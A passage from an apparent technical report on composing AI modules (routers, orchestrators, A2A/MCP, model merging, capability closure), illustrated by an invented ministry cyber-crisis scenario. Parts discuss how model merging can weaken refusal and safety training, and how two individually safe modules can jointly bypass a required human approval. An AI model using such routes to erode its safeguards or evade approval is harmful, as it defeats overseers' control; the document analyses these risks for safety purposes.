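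A router sends each request, more or less unchanged, to one module and returns that module's answer to the user. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial router called Fugu, a language model with a small extra component that scores every model in a pool. Fugu uses these scores to pick a model without writing any text, so it adds little delay. To train it, the company ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers, then taught Fugu to predict which models would do well on which questions.

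If a router picks the wrong module, the user gets one confident answer and no sign that another module would have done better. On SWE Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, Fugu scored 59.0, while Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in its pool, scored 69.2 alone. The scores may come from different test set-ups, but a router that always picked Opus should have scored close to 69. Routing worked better on Terminal Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks through a command line. Fugu chose a model at every turn, switched from GPT-5.5 to Opus for difficult debugging, and scored 80.2, while GPT-5.5 scored 78.2 alone.

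If the chosen module doesn't respond, a router can send the request to another that does the same job. But the ministry's problem needs all three fields at once, so a router could help only with simpler requests, such as checking whether an alert is genuine. The system in *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) handles both kinds of request by first classifying each task as needing one model, one agent with tools, or several agents.

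### Orchestrators

An orchestrator splits a task into pieces, sends each piece to a module with an instruction and some background, and assembles the results. It can be an ordinary program, but in recent systems it is usually a language model. In *AOrchestra* (2026), each assignment has four fields: the instruction, the context, the tools the recipient may use, and the model that will do the work.

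*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format. Each step of a plan consists of a subtask in plain language, the number of the model that will do it, and a list of the earlier answers that model can see. For one programming puzzle, the orchestrator had model 2 devise a method without access to any other model's answers. It then had model 0 write the method as Python code, with access to model 2's answer.

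An orchestrator can respond to a suspicious answer by sending it to a different module for checking, or by querying the same module again with more information. If a module doesn't respond, the orchestrator can retry, find a substitute or report that a piece is missing. The orchestrator's own errors are harder to catch because it controls what every module receives. It is also a single point of failure, since no module has the whole task.

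### Shared workspaces and voting

In a shared workspace, every module reads from and writes to a common store, like the whiteboard in an incident room. Each module contributes when it finds something there that it can use. No module is in charge by default, so the designer needs rules for who may change an entry and when the work is finished. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, proposes a shared memory that records commitments, the reasons for them and any contradictions, and allows changes to be undone. At the ministry, if the cyber-defence module withdrew its claim that the intruder could not spread, such a memory could also withdraw the ranking based on that claim.

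A wrong entry in a shared workspace reaches every module at once. If two modules then repeat it, a third may treat the repetitions as independent confirmation. Sakana AI's engineers describe a related failure they call orchestration collapse, in which the first model to act sets the direction for all the others, and the later models add little. To prevent this, they let a model see another's current work only when an access list allows it. The models still share a memory of earlier jobs in the same conversation, so they don't have to search for the same facts again. Crashes are also easy to miss in a shared workspace, because a crashed module posts nothing, just like a module with nothing to report.

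Voting is for modules that answer the same question. Each module sends only its answer to a program that counts the votes and applies a rule to choose the result. If three modules are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, but this falls to 80 per cent if they all make the same mistakes. If one module gives no answer, the other two may disagree, so the rule also has to cover ties.

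The ministry can't combine its three modules by voting, because they handle different questions. It could buy three psychology modules and combine their forecasts, but its choice of plan could then depend on the rule for combining them. Suppose two of the modules give the fast containment plan a 2 per cent chance of causing escalation and the third gives it 14 per cent. The average is 6 per cent and the median is 2 per cent. The fast and slow plans are equally good when that chance is 5 per cent, so the ministry would choose the slow plan if it used the average and the fast plan if it used the median. The person who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, would have decided between the plans without knowing it.

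### The border crisis with an orchestrator

The table follows the ministry's problem through an orchestrated composite, using the same invented figures as before.

| Step | From and to | Content of the hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials to orchestrator | Get the intruder out without alarming the neighbour. Count escalation as 100 points of harm. The duty officer must approve any disconnection. |
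| 2 | Orchestrator to cyber defence | List the ways to contain the intruder tonight, the services each would interrupt and for how long, and the damage each would leave. |
| 3 | Cyber defence to orchestrator | Fast plan: fuel scheduler offline for nine hours, 1 point of damage. Slow plan: one depot offline at a time, 4 points of damage. |
| 4 | Orchestrator to psychology | How likely are the neighbour's leaders to escalate if all fuel convoys near the border stop for nine hours without warning? How likely if the convoys keep running with some delays, and the general staff receives a private message? |
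| 5 | Psychology to orchestrator | 10 per cent if the convoys stop, 2 per cent if they keep running. |
| 6 | Orchestrator to strategy | Both plans, with the damage, the forecasts and the officials' scale of harm. |
| 7 | Strategy to orchestrator | Slow plan first with 6 points, fast plan second with 11. The order reverses if the fast plan's risk of escalation is below 5 per cent. |
| 8 | Orchestrator to cyber defence | Check the latest logs. Can the intruder spread faster than technicians can isolate the depots? |
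| 9 | Cyber defence to orchestrator | No sign of it so far. |
| 10 | Orchestrator to duty officer | Recommend the slow plan and the private message. The fast plan, the forecasts and the 5 per cent threshold are attached. |

Much of the difficult work happens between steps 3 and 4. The cyber-defence module reports that a scheduler will be offline, and the orchestrator has to infer that the convoys will stop and that the neighbour will be able to see this. None of the three modules specialises in that inference. If the orchestrator had described the fast plan as "nine hours of maintenance on a scheduling system", the psychology module might have returned 2 per cent. The fast plan would then have ranked first, even though every module had answered its question correctly.

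A missing forecast at step 5 could have the same effect. If the orchestrator filled the gap with the strategy module's original guess of 2 per cent, the duty officer would receive a recommendation for the fast plan and no sign that the psychology module had been offline. The orchestrator should instead report the forecast as missing and give the 5 per cent threshold, so that officials can judge whether the risk is above or below it.

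Steps 8 and 9 are the reason to prefer an orchestrator to a chain here. The slow plan is feasible only while the intruder stays slow, and the intruder could speed up while the other modules are working.

### What a hand-off can lose

Language models can easily exchange ordinary sentences, but those sentences can leave out numbers that another module needs. Suppose the psychology module reports its 10 per cent estimate as "there is some risk that the neighbour will escalate". The strategy module then has to guess a number for its calculation. If it guesses 3 per cent, the fast plan scores 4 points and wrongly ranks first.

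The sentence also omits that the 10 per cent forecast was conditional on the convoys stopping, so the strategy module might apply the same risk to both plans. The plans would then differ only in the damage they left, so the fast plan would rank first whatever the risk was.

Sending only the number 10 means the strategy module does not have to infer a figure, but it omits the uncertainty in the psychology module's estimate. If the estimate has a range of 3 to 20 per cent, that range includes the 5 per cent threshold, and the duty officer should know that the ranking could easily be wrong.

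Labels cause errors when two fields use the same words differently. The psychology module might use "high risk" for anything several times more likely than usual, including a 10 per cent chance of escalation, while the cyber-defence module uses it for anything more likely than not. A strategy module that learned the phrase from network reports might then interpret the psychology module's "high risk" as 60 per cent. The fast plan would score 61 points, and the strategy module would choose almost any slow plan over it, including one that let the intruder wreck several depots.

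A useful hand-off would include the event, the condition, the period, the estimate and its range, for example: "10 per cent, range 3 to 20, that the neighbour moves more troops to the border within three days if the convoys stop without explanation." This takes a few more words, and someone has to agree on the format with three suppliers before the crisis.

### Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

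Companies that connected agents from different makers used to write new integration code for every pair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Shared protocols now handle much of this integration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. At the ministry, the cyber-defence module could reach the log database through MCP, and the orchestrator could assign it tasks through A2A.

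The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is already very common, with over 400 million downloads of its developer kits a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The July 2026 version made the protocol stateless, so each request has to carry whatever the server needs to answer it. Developers can still track a longer job by passing an explicit reference to it, which also makes the job's state visible to the model (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server may ask the user for missing information only while it is working on a request, so every such question traces back to something the user or the user's agent started.

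Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it standardises four things:

- an agent card, which describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to log in
- a task, which has an identifying number, a history and a current state
- a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced

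The task states help an orchestrator detect when a module has not produced an answer. A task can be completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can be waiting for more input or for authorisation. If the psychology module returns "failed", the orchestrator can detect that the forecast is missing. But no state marks an answer as wrong, so a forecast of 10 per cent arrives as "completed" even if the true figure is 4.

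A2A also treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the ministry would not see a supplier's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This makes it much easier for competitors to connect their products, and the Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations support the protocol. But if two suppliers' psychology modules ran on the same model, nothing in the exchange would show it, and the ministry might treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

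An orchestrator has to choose modules from their agent cards, which are descriptions written by the suppliers. Ghumare calls the examples on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation". Suppliers can now sign their cards cryptographically, which shows who issued a card but not whether the module performs well.

The protocols also leave the arrangement of the agents to the integrator. Microsoft (2026) lets developers run A2A agents one after another, all at once, in a group chat, or with each passing the work on to the next. A2A's structured data can include an estimate with its range, but the protocol does not define "escalation" or "high risk", so the ministry and its suppliers would have to define those terms themselves.

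### Orchestrators trained for the job

A developer can make an orchestrator by giving an ordinary language model instructions and a list of modules. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolOrchestra* that this was unreliable, even with a strong model. With basic tools such as web search, GPT-5 correctly answered 35.1 per cent of the questions they used from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. When they also let it call other models, its score fell to 21.2 per cent, because it often passed the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. The small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5, and its score rose from 4.7 to 30.6 per cent.

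Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the choices that earned the most reward more likely. The orchestrator earned a reward only for solved tasks, and the amount depended on the cost, the time taken and whether it had followed the user's preferences about tools. The trained orchestrator scored 37.1 per cent on the same exam. Its average cost across this exam and another test was about 9 cents per task, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5 with basic tools.

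The orchestrator's choices still depended on the available modules and their descriptions. Su and colleagues had a language model write each description from that module's attempts at ten tasks, which is little evidence of what a module can do. When they replaced the pool with models not used in the orchestrator's training, and left out GPT-5, its score on the exam fell to 22.0 per cent. It still beat the untrained orchestrators with the same pool, so it had learned something general about delegation, but it could not compensate for weaker modules.

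Nielsen and colleagues trained a similarly small model, the Conductor, on only 960 problems. During training, each plan scored 0 if the software could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong final answer, and 1 if the answer was correct. At first, the Conductor assigned sensible subtasks but did not ask models to check each other's work. By the end it was using planners, checkers and rounds of revision, although nobody had shown it when to use them. It averaged 77.3 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best of its worker models. Calling models several times could explain some of that gain, but the Conductor also beat workers that could revise their own answers up to five times.

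Sakana AI, where most of that team works, built the Conductor into a commercial product called Fugu-Ultra. The published results are good but uneven. In June 2026, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 on SWE Bench Pro, well ahead of Opus 4.8's 69.2. It practically tied with Opus on Humanity's Last Exam (50.0 to 49.8), and GPT-5.5 beat it at finding details in very long texts. In another test, agents ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra had the best average result, but its lead over the next model was smaller than the typical variation between its own runs.

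Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that the September version had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, although its pool did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. One of those five is the company's own. The result is still impressive because it means an integrator can compete with the strongest single models using only models it can buy or download.

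Some orchestrators write the whole plan before anything runs, while others decide each step after seeing the last result. A complete plan would let the ministry's duty officer read it first. But the orchestrator then has to specify in advance how every output will reach the module that needs it, and *AgentOrch* (2026) shows that models often get this wrong. Their plans improved when they could revise them after trial runs. For three models, about 75 per cent of that improvement could be achieved using only errors that software can detect without running the plan. This is encouraging for the ministry, which can't do a trial run of disconnecting its fuel scheduler. Training on complete plans also helped, raising accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average when each model used the training method that suited it best.

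The ministry could train an orchestrator without changing its suppliers' modules. *E³-Orch* (2026), for example, trains only the orchestrator and freezes everything it calls. But training requires a way to reward good results, and these orchestrators learned mostly from mathematics, programming and factual questions with known answers. The ministry's problem has no known answers, so the ministry would have to use an orchestrator that learned to delegate on other problems and hope that the skill carried over.

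### Merging models

Model merging joins modules without any messages. A specialist model usually starts as a copy of a general base model, which its maker then trains further on one field. This training changes the weights, and merging adds the changes from several specialists back to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ × (θᵢ − θ_base)

Here θ_base is the weights of the base model, θᵢ is the weights of specialist *i*, and λᵢ is a scaling factor that controls how much of that specialist's change to include. The difference in brackets is called a task vector. If one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a psychology specialist and 0.47 in a strategy specialist, and both scaling factors are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515. The computer repeats this for every weight. Merging needs no further training, which helps to explain why public websites now host tens of thousands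 of merged models, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026).

The formula requires specialists that share a base. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so the weights of one can't be subtracted from those of the other. Two models with the same design, if trained separately from the start, will usually be organised differently, and a weight that helps one with grammar may help the other with arithmetic. The integrator also needs access to the weights. An integrator could try merging Centaur, the psychology model from the last section, with a cyber-defence model that also started from Llama 3.1 70B. Merging Centaur with GPT-5.5 would require weights that only OpenAI has, and the two models' different designs would still be a problem.

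In the example above, the two specialists changed the same weight in opposite directions, so merging them cancelled part of each change. This is called interference, and it tends to get worse as more specialists are merged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the original experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, in which pairs of merged specialists kept 98.9 per cent of their specialised performance and a merge of eight kept 91.2 per cent. A single model trained on all eight tasks kept 99.4 per cent. Those models classified images, so the exact figures may not apply to language models.

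Several methods are meant to reduce interference. TIES drops the smallest changes, then picks either an increase or a decrease for each weight where the specialists' changes conflict. DARE drops changes at random. Both can help, but they can also favour whichever specialist changed more during training.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, show that merging two models can preserve one model's skill while ruining the other's. They trained two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests from 0 to 3 and was right 77 per cent of the time. The other learned to refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised to get around its safety training, and refused 88 per cent of the disguised ones. They then merged the two in four different ways. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent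 of the disguised requests, but even the best at grading got only 12.9 per cent of grades right. Guessing would get about 25 per cent, so the merged models had probably stopped giving usable grades most of the time.

The two specialists' task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, so their changes did not oppose each other. Ilharco and colleagues had suggested this as a reason why merging works so well. But the refusal specialist's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, partly because it was trained on 262,000 examples, against 9,000 for the grading specialist. When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal set to 9,000, three of the four merging methods still failed to preserve grading. The fourth got 20 per cent of the grades right, but its refusal rate fell to 29 per cent. The experiment covers only one small model and one pair of skills. It also used equal scaling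 factors, and a better choice of factors might have preserved both skills.

Refusal survived in that experiment because one of the specialists had trained heavily on it. More commonly, a skill such as mathematics or programming is added to a base model that already has safety training. *When Skills Meet Safety* cites earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that careless merging weakens this safety training. It also cites later studies in which harmful answers rose sharply in the worst cases. Some newer methods try to prevent this: SafeMERGE merges only selected layers, while LED-Merging identifies the weights where safety and skill conflict and keeps the two sets of changes apart. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a merged model's safety may vary with the ability it is using, so an average safety score can hide a weakness in one field. For example,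 a merged model for the ministry might refuse dangerous requests about politics but answer similar ones about networks.

Unlike modules that exchange messages, a merged model answers in one call and doesn't have to put a psychological forecast into words before using it for strategy. However, the original modules can no longer be inspected separately. Choudhary and colleagues looked for the grading skill in the merged models' attention heads, small components that control which parts of a text the model draws on at each point. About half or more of the heads that the grading specialist needed were still important after merging, yet the skill was gone. Someone who checked only the heads would have wrongly concluded that the skill had survived.

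With separate modules, officials can review the ten hand-offs and find that the psychology module reported 10 per cent, or that the orchestrator described the halt as maintenance. They can replace the psychology module without touching the firewall, and they can give the cyber-defence module a firewall account that the other two can't use. A merged model has one set of permissions for all its skills, and its answer doesn't show which specialist's training produced which part. The ministry may end up with merged models anyway, because a supplier can merge several specialists into the module it delivers and doesn't have to disclose this in the A2A agent card.

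## How a combination gains abilities that no module has

The ministry's composite can draw up a repair schedule that accounts for the neighbour's reaction, which none of its three modules can do alone. Two papers propose explanations for such gains. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) treats an ability as something a system either has or lacks, and works out which abilities enable others. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives each ability a score and works out how well a team performs when its members are good at different things.

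### Capability closure

Spera describes a system using a list of abilities and a list of rules. Each rule specifies the abilities a system must have at the same time to gain another one. A rule that requires more than one ability is called a conjunctive dependency. Mathematicians call the whole structure a directed hypergraph. It resembles a flow chart of abilities, except that an arrow can start from several boxes and works only if the system has the abilities in all of them.

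The capability closure of a starting set *A* is everything a system can reach from *A* by applying the rules. A computer finds it by repeating one step:

C₀ = *A*

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus every ability *v* for which some rule *Q* → *v* has all of *Q* in Cᵢ

The computer stops when a step adds nothing, and the set it has by then is the closure.

Four abilities matter to the ministry:

- P: forecast how the neighbour's leaders would react to a response
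- S: rank responses by expected harm
- N: list what technicians can do to the network tonight, and with what effects
- R: recommend a repair schedule that takes account of the neighbour's reaction

The rule {P, S, N} → R connects them. If the ministry starts with P, S and N, the first step adds R and the next adds nothing, so the closure is {P, S, N, R}. Without the psychology module, the ministry starts with only S and N, so the rule never applies and the closure is {S, N}. Removing either of the other modules blocks R in the same way.

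Spera calls an ability emergent if a system can reach it only by using a conjunctive dependency, so R is emergent. Estimating how long each containment plan would take is not emergent, because that ability follows from N alone.

The method also identifies near misses, where a system lacks only one requirement of a rule. A ministry that already had the psychology and strategy modules could see that buying a cyber-defence module would give it R as well as N. It could also check whether the purchase would add an ability it did not want.

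### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Suppose the ministry forbids its software to disconnect a server without the duty officer's approval. One module can write firewall commands but can't send them, and another sends any command it receives but can't write one. Neither can disconnect a server alone, but together they can do it without approval unless something between them enforces the requirement.

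Spera's central theorem, which covers all such cases, states that there are sets of abilities *A* and *B* such that neither can reach a forbidden ability, but their union can. The proof needs only three abilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, with *f* forbidden, and one rule, {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*. Let *A* = {*u*₁} and *B* = {*u*₂}. The rule applies to neither set, so each is its own closure and neither contains *f*. The union {*u*₁, *u*₂} contains both abilities the rule requires, so its closure contains *f*. Lem's toothpaste and baldness treatment have exactly this structure.

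The failure can't happen if every rule has a single requirement, because each ability in the closure can then be traced back, one rule at a time, to a single starting ability. That starting ability belongs to *A* or to *B*, so one of them could have reached the same result alone. Spera slightly overstates the problem by writing that any system with conjunctive rules will have it. It occurs only if the forbidden ability depends on a conjunctive rule and the requirements are split between the parts.

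Spera illustrates the theorem with a telephone company's customer-service system, which has 12 numbered abilities. A billing agent has abilities 1 to 5, and a payment agent has abilities 1, 2 and 10. Abilities 3 and 10 together unlock ability 12, which a security standard for card payments forbids. Spera says that each agent is safe alone and the pair is unsafe, but the payment agent can reach ability 12 by itself. Another of the system's rules gives ability 3 to any agent that has ability 1, so the payment agent gains ability 3 and can combine it with ability 10.

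This slip doesn't affect the theorem, whose proof is sound. But it shows how easily a person can miss a two-step chain, even in a system with only six rules, which is a fairly good reason to leave the job to software.

### How much computing this takes

Finding a closure takes little computation. With *n* abilities, *m* rules and at most *k* requirements per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 abilities and 5,000 rules with up to three requirements each, that is about 16,000 basic steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Checking whether a system can reach a forbidden ability is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Splitting the work among many processors probably would not speed it up much.

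Spera's main new result is that when a supplier adds or changes a rule, the software has to recheck only the abilities that depend on that rule. But to find out whether a rule with *k* requirements now adds anything, any program has to check all *k* of them and the ability they unlock.

Another of the complexity results appears to be wrong. Call a set of abilities minimally unsafe if it can reach a forbidden ability but cannot do so after losing any one member. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known. But a computer can decide this by finding the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each member left out in turn. A set of ten abilities requires eleven closures, each quick to compute. Smaller subsets need no check, because removing abilities never adds anything to a closure.

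Listing every minimally unsafe set can be hard. If a forbidden ability needs 20 ingredients and two different modules can supply each one, there are 2²⁰ minimal combinations of suppliers, or just over a million. Spera's claim relies on earlier work about minimal transversals, which are sets that touch every edge of a hypergraph and stop doing so if they lose any member. Checking one of these is also easy, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm can list them all is an open question, according to *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (2024). So the ministry could quickly check any composite it was considering, but a complete catalogue of the combinations to avoid might be too long to write down.

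### Conjunctive dependencies in 900 tool-use records

Conjunctive dependencies matter because they are fairly common. Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using tools and found at least one such dependency in 42.6 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39.4 to 45.8. A typical case might be an agent that can book a train only after it has found both a departure time and a valid payment card.

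The records come from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, although Spera also presents the percentage as a result from the telephone company's system. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and people checked a tenth of the records.

The figure is reasonable evidence that tasks often need several things at once. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when somebody joins modules from different makers, because a single agent with several tools can also have a conjunctive dependency. Most of these dependencies are harmless. For example, an agent may need both a timetable and a payment card to buy a ticket, but nobody would call that a new ability.

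Spera also reports that an ordinary workflow planner broke conjunctive rules in 38.2 per cent of the sessions that contained one, by going ahead before every requirement was in place. The planner based on closure never did this, but it waits for every requirement by design, so the result only confirms that the software follows its own rule.

### What the closure leaves out

Spera concedes that the link between these hypergraphs and Horn clauses is "classical". Horn clauses are if-then rules of this form, and Datalog, the database language in the paper's title, is built from them. Spera relies on a 1976 theorem to show that the closure and a Datalog program give the same answer. The mathematics is still correct, but its age makes the word "emergent" less impressive. R appears in the ministry's closure because somebody wrote a rule that ends in R. With thousands of rules, the consequences could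 surprise even the people who wrote the rules, but the method can't find an ability that depends on a rule nobody thought of.

A rule can also be incomplete. The rule for R doesn't include the orchestrator's inference that taking the fuel scheduler offline would visibly stop the convoys. If R needs that inference as a fourth ability, the closure of {P, S, N} should not contain R, and the ministry would wrongly conclude from the calculation that its composite could do the job.

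Software can learn rules from records of past sessions, but Spera calls the existing guarantee on how many records this takes "loose". The records also cover only combinations already tried, and a ministry joining three modules for the first time has no records of its own.

Treating abilities as present or absent also ignores how accurate they are. A psychology module that reports a 10 per cent risk of escalation has ability P whether the true risk is 10 per cent or 4 per cent. If the module goes offline, R disappears from the closure, but the real software might fill the gap with a guess and still print a ranking. Spera has a version in which each rule works only with some probability, but it assumes that rules succeed or fail independently, whereas one bad hand-off in a composite can spoil several later steps.

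The closure can also only grow, and Spera acknowledges that it doesn't cover abilities that a system can lose or whose meaning depends on context. The ministry has both kinds. The fast containment plan switches off the fuel scheduler, so using one ability removes another. Isolating one depot at a time is useful only while the intruder stays slow.

Spera works at Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, so there is a commercial interest in its success. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) applies the method to customer service, and its estimates of extra revenue are projections, not measurements. These facts don't count against the proof, which anyone can check quickly, but they are a reason to want an independent test on a working system before relying on the method.

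### The capability envelope

Imas, Koh and Legg, of Google DeepMind, developed a model of how AI might change firms and wages, but it also applies to teams of specialised AI systems. They score every person or AI on each skill, then average a team's scores skill by skill. The capability envelope is the set of all average skill profiles possible for teams drawn from the given members.

They then combine a team's averages into one number, its competence. For two skills with averages *y*₁ and *y*₂, this is the harmonic mean:

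*L* = 2 / (1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂)

A low skill makes its fraction large, which pulls the result down heavily. The economists take this idea partly from Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In Imas and colleagues' example, a coder scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Working alone, each has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. Even with two coders for every writer, the team reaches 4.64. They call this gain from combining specialists mosaic intelligence.

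The gain comes from averaging the members' skills before combining them, which lets the writer's 9 make up for the coder's 1. No member has learned anything new. The gain disappears if the members are all alike. Any number of copies of one model have the same profile, so their envelope is a single point.

### Three specialists

Suppose the ministry's psychology, strategy and cyber-defence modules have the profiles (9, 1, 1), (1, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 9) in those three skills. Each module's competence alone is 3 / (1/9 + 1 + 1), or about 1.42. An evenly mixed team averages 11/3 in every skill, so its competence is about 3.67.

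A perfect orchestrator would send each part of a task to the module that is best at it, so every part, and therefore the whole task, would score 9. This makes an average of the modules' scores an odd way to describe the composite. An average would suit a system in which the cyber-defence module contributed a third of the psychological forecast, which no sensible integrator would build.

The gain depends on how much a weak skill harms the result:

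| How skills combine | One module alone | Evenly mixed team | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.42 | 3.67 | 9 |
| Lowest skill | 1 | 3.67 | 9 |

If strength in one field fully made up for weakness in another, the ordinary average would be the right measure and an even mix would add nothing. If the result were only as good as its weakest part, the gain would be even larger than with the harmonic mean. This weakest-part measure also connects the envelope to capability closure. If each requirement is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, the lowest score is 1 only when the system has all of them, which is Spera's rule.

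The ministry's problem is probably close to that extreme, because a bad enough forecast leads to the wrong plan however well the technicians understand the network. Routing errors therefore do a lot of damage. If the orchestrator sends the psychology question to the cyber-defence module and routes the other two correctly, the profile becomes (1, 9, 9). Its harmonic mean is about 2.45, lower than the evenly mixed team's.

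The 9 for perfect routing makes sense if the scores measure the quality of an answer. In another version of the model by Imas and colleagues, members divide their time among tasks and the scores measure output. Three specialists who each spend all their time on their own part would then produce 9 in total, or 3 each. These figures aren't comparable with the 3.67, because the averaging version counts all of a member's skills at once, as if the coder could write and code in the same hour.

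Neither averaging nor routing can raise any single skill above the best module's score, so the composite's forecast of the neighbour's reaction is at most as good as the psychology module's. However, the model leaves out one benefit of combining modules because it treats their skills as fixed. The psychology module's forecast improves when it is given information about how long the convoys will stop.

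### Coordination as a separate ability

A team can have the right skills and still work badly together. Imas and colleagues therefore give each member a further score for coordination, which affects how output changes as the team grows. In their example, the output per member of a team of *m* members is

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1)

where *c* is the team's average coordination and φ = 1.75. The middle factor represents the benefit of dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor represents the cost of keeping everyone informed. It shrinks as the team grows, as long as *c* is below 1.

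Output per member is highest when a team has φ/(1 − *c*) − 1 members. The coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. More competence raises output by the same proportion at every size, so the best size stays the same, but better coordination makes larger teams worthwhile.

This lets a member who is poor at every task still be valuable. The example includes coordinators who score only 1 for both coding and writing, but 0.97 for coordination. Adding one to a balanced team of six raises the team's total output from about 83 to 91, an increase far greater than the coordinator's output alone. The small orchestrator that Su and colleagues trained is a roughly similar real case. It was weak alone but did well once it had learned to delegate.

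If *c* rose above 1, each extra member would make the others more productive, and output per member would grow without limit. In published measurements, *c* is well below 1 for today's AI teams.

Imas and colleagues describe their formula as "a little 'ad hoc'" and say that their scenarios are not forecasts. The formula also calculates quantities of output, whereas the ministry wants one good recommendation. Separating skill from coordination is still useful because it gives two possible explanations when a composite performs poorly. A better psychology module would fix a lack of skill, but it wouldn't fix an orchestrator that describes a halt in military traffic as maintenance.

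### New abilities and more of the same

The same example shows two kinds of gain. A coder working alone produces 3.6 units. In a team of six coders, each produces 5.0, because they can divide the work. In a team of three coders and three writers, each member produces 13.8. The increase from 3.6 to 5.0 comes from having more of the same workers, and the increase from 5.0 to 13.8 comes from combining different ones.

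Even the larger increase in score becomes a new ability only if a task has a minimum standard that no module could meet alone. Suppose the ministry's job requires a score of at least 3 in each of the three skills. No single module qualifies, but the evenly mixed team does, with 3.67 in each. If the job requires at least 5 in each, the scores must total at least 15. Each module's scores total 11, and so do the averages of any team made from them, so no mix qualifies and only good routing would be enough.

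A practical test for a new ability is to give one module far more time, money and attempts at the task, but no new skills or information. If it can then do the task, combining it with other modules brought one of the following gains rather than a new ability.

**Speed.** Three modules that each need two hours can finish in two hours instead of six if they work at the same time. The time saved can be very valuable, and Imas and colleagues point out that a standard estimate of how AI teams scale leaves it out. If a ministry has only four hours, a plan that takes six is no use to it, although in that case it lacks time rather than skill.

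A cheap orchestrator that calls an expensive model only for the difficult parts may do the same work for less money. This makes an existing ability affordable to more people, but doesn't create a new one.

If a repair agent fixes a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent attempts will produce at least one fix about 88 per cent of the time. Somebody still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and this is much easier for a software patch than for a ranking of responses to a foreign government. Extra attempts therefore help the cyber-defence module much more than the strategy module.

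The ministry's repair schedule passes the test for a new ability. A thousand copies of the cyber-defence module would produce many containment plans but no forecast of how the neighbour would react, and a thousand runs of the strategy module would still depend on its own guess about the neighbour's leaders. The composite may also be faster than an officer who copies answers from one program to another, but its speed isn't what makes the schedule possible. The ability is new only in comparison with the modules, since a team of human experts could already produce such a schedule.

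The conclusion also assumes that each module lacks the others' skills. That is less certain when all three run on general-purpose models, since the strategy module may be able to forecast the neighbour's reaction reasonably well given the right information. In that case, the psychology module improves the forecast but doesn't add a missing ability. The ministry could check by giving the strategy module everything the psychology module receives and seeing whether it still puts the risk of escalation at 2 per cent.

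## Systems that already join two or more of these fields

Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, joins a planner to a model of human behaviour and has beaten human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the system. A US intelligence programme joins psychology to cyber defence, and the US Army is training AI agents for cyber work. The evidence that the parts work well together is much stronger for Cicero than for the other two.

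### Cicero: strategy and psychology

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They compete for marked places on the map called supply centres, and a player who holds a majority of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at the same time. One player's army can support another player's attack, so everybody needs allies, but no promise is binding.

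A program can become unbeatable at a two-player game like chess by playing against itself. Meta's researchers had earlier tried this with a version of Diplomacy that allowed no talking. Their program was superhuman in two-player games but did poorly against several people at once, because it had learned to play in ways human allies did not expect. This is quite direct evidence that a strategy module can need a model of people.

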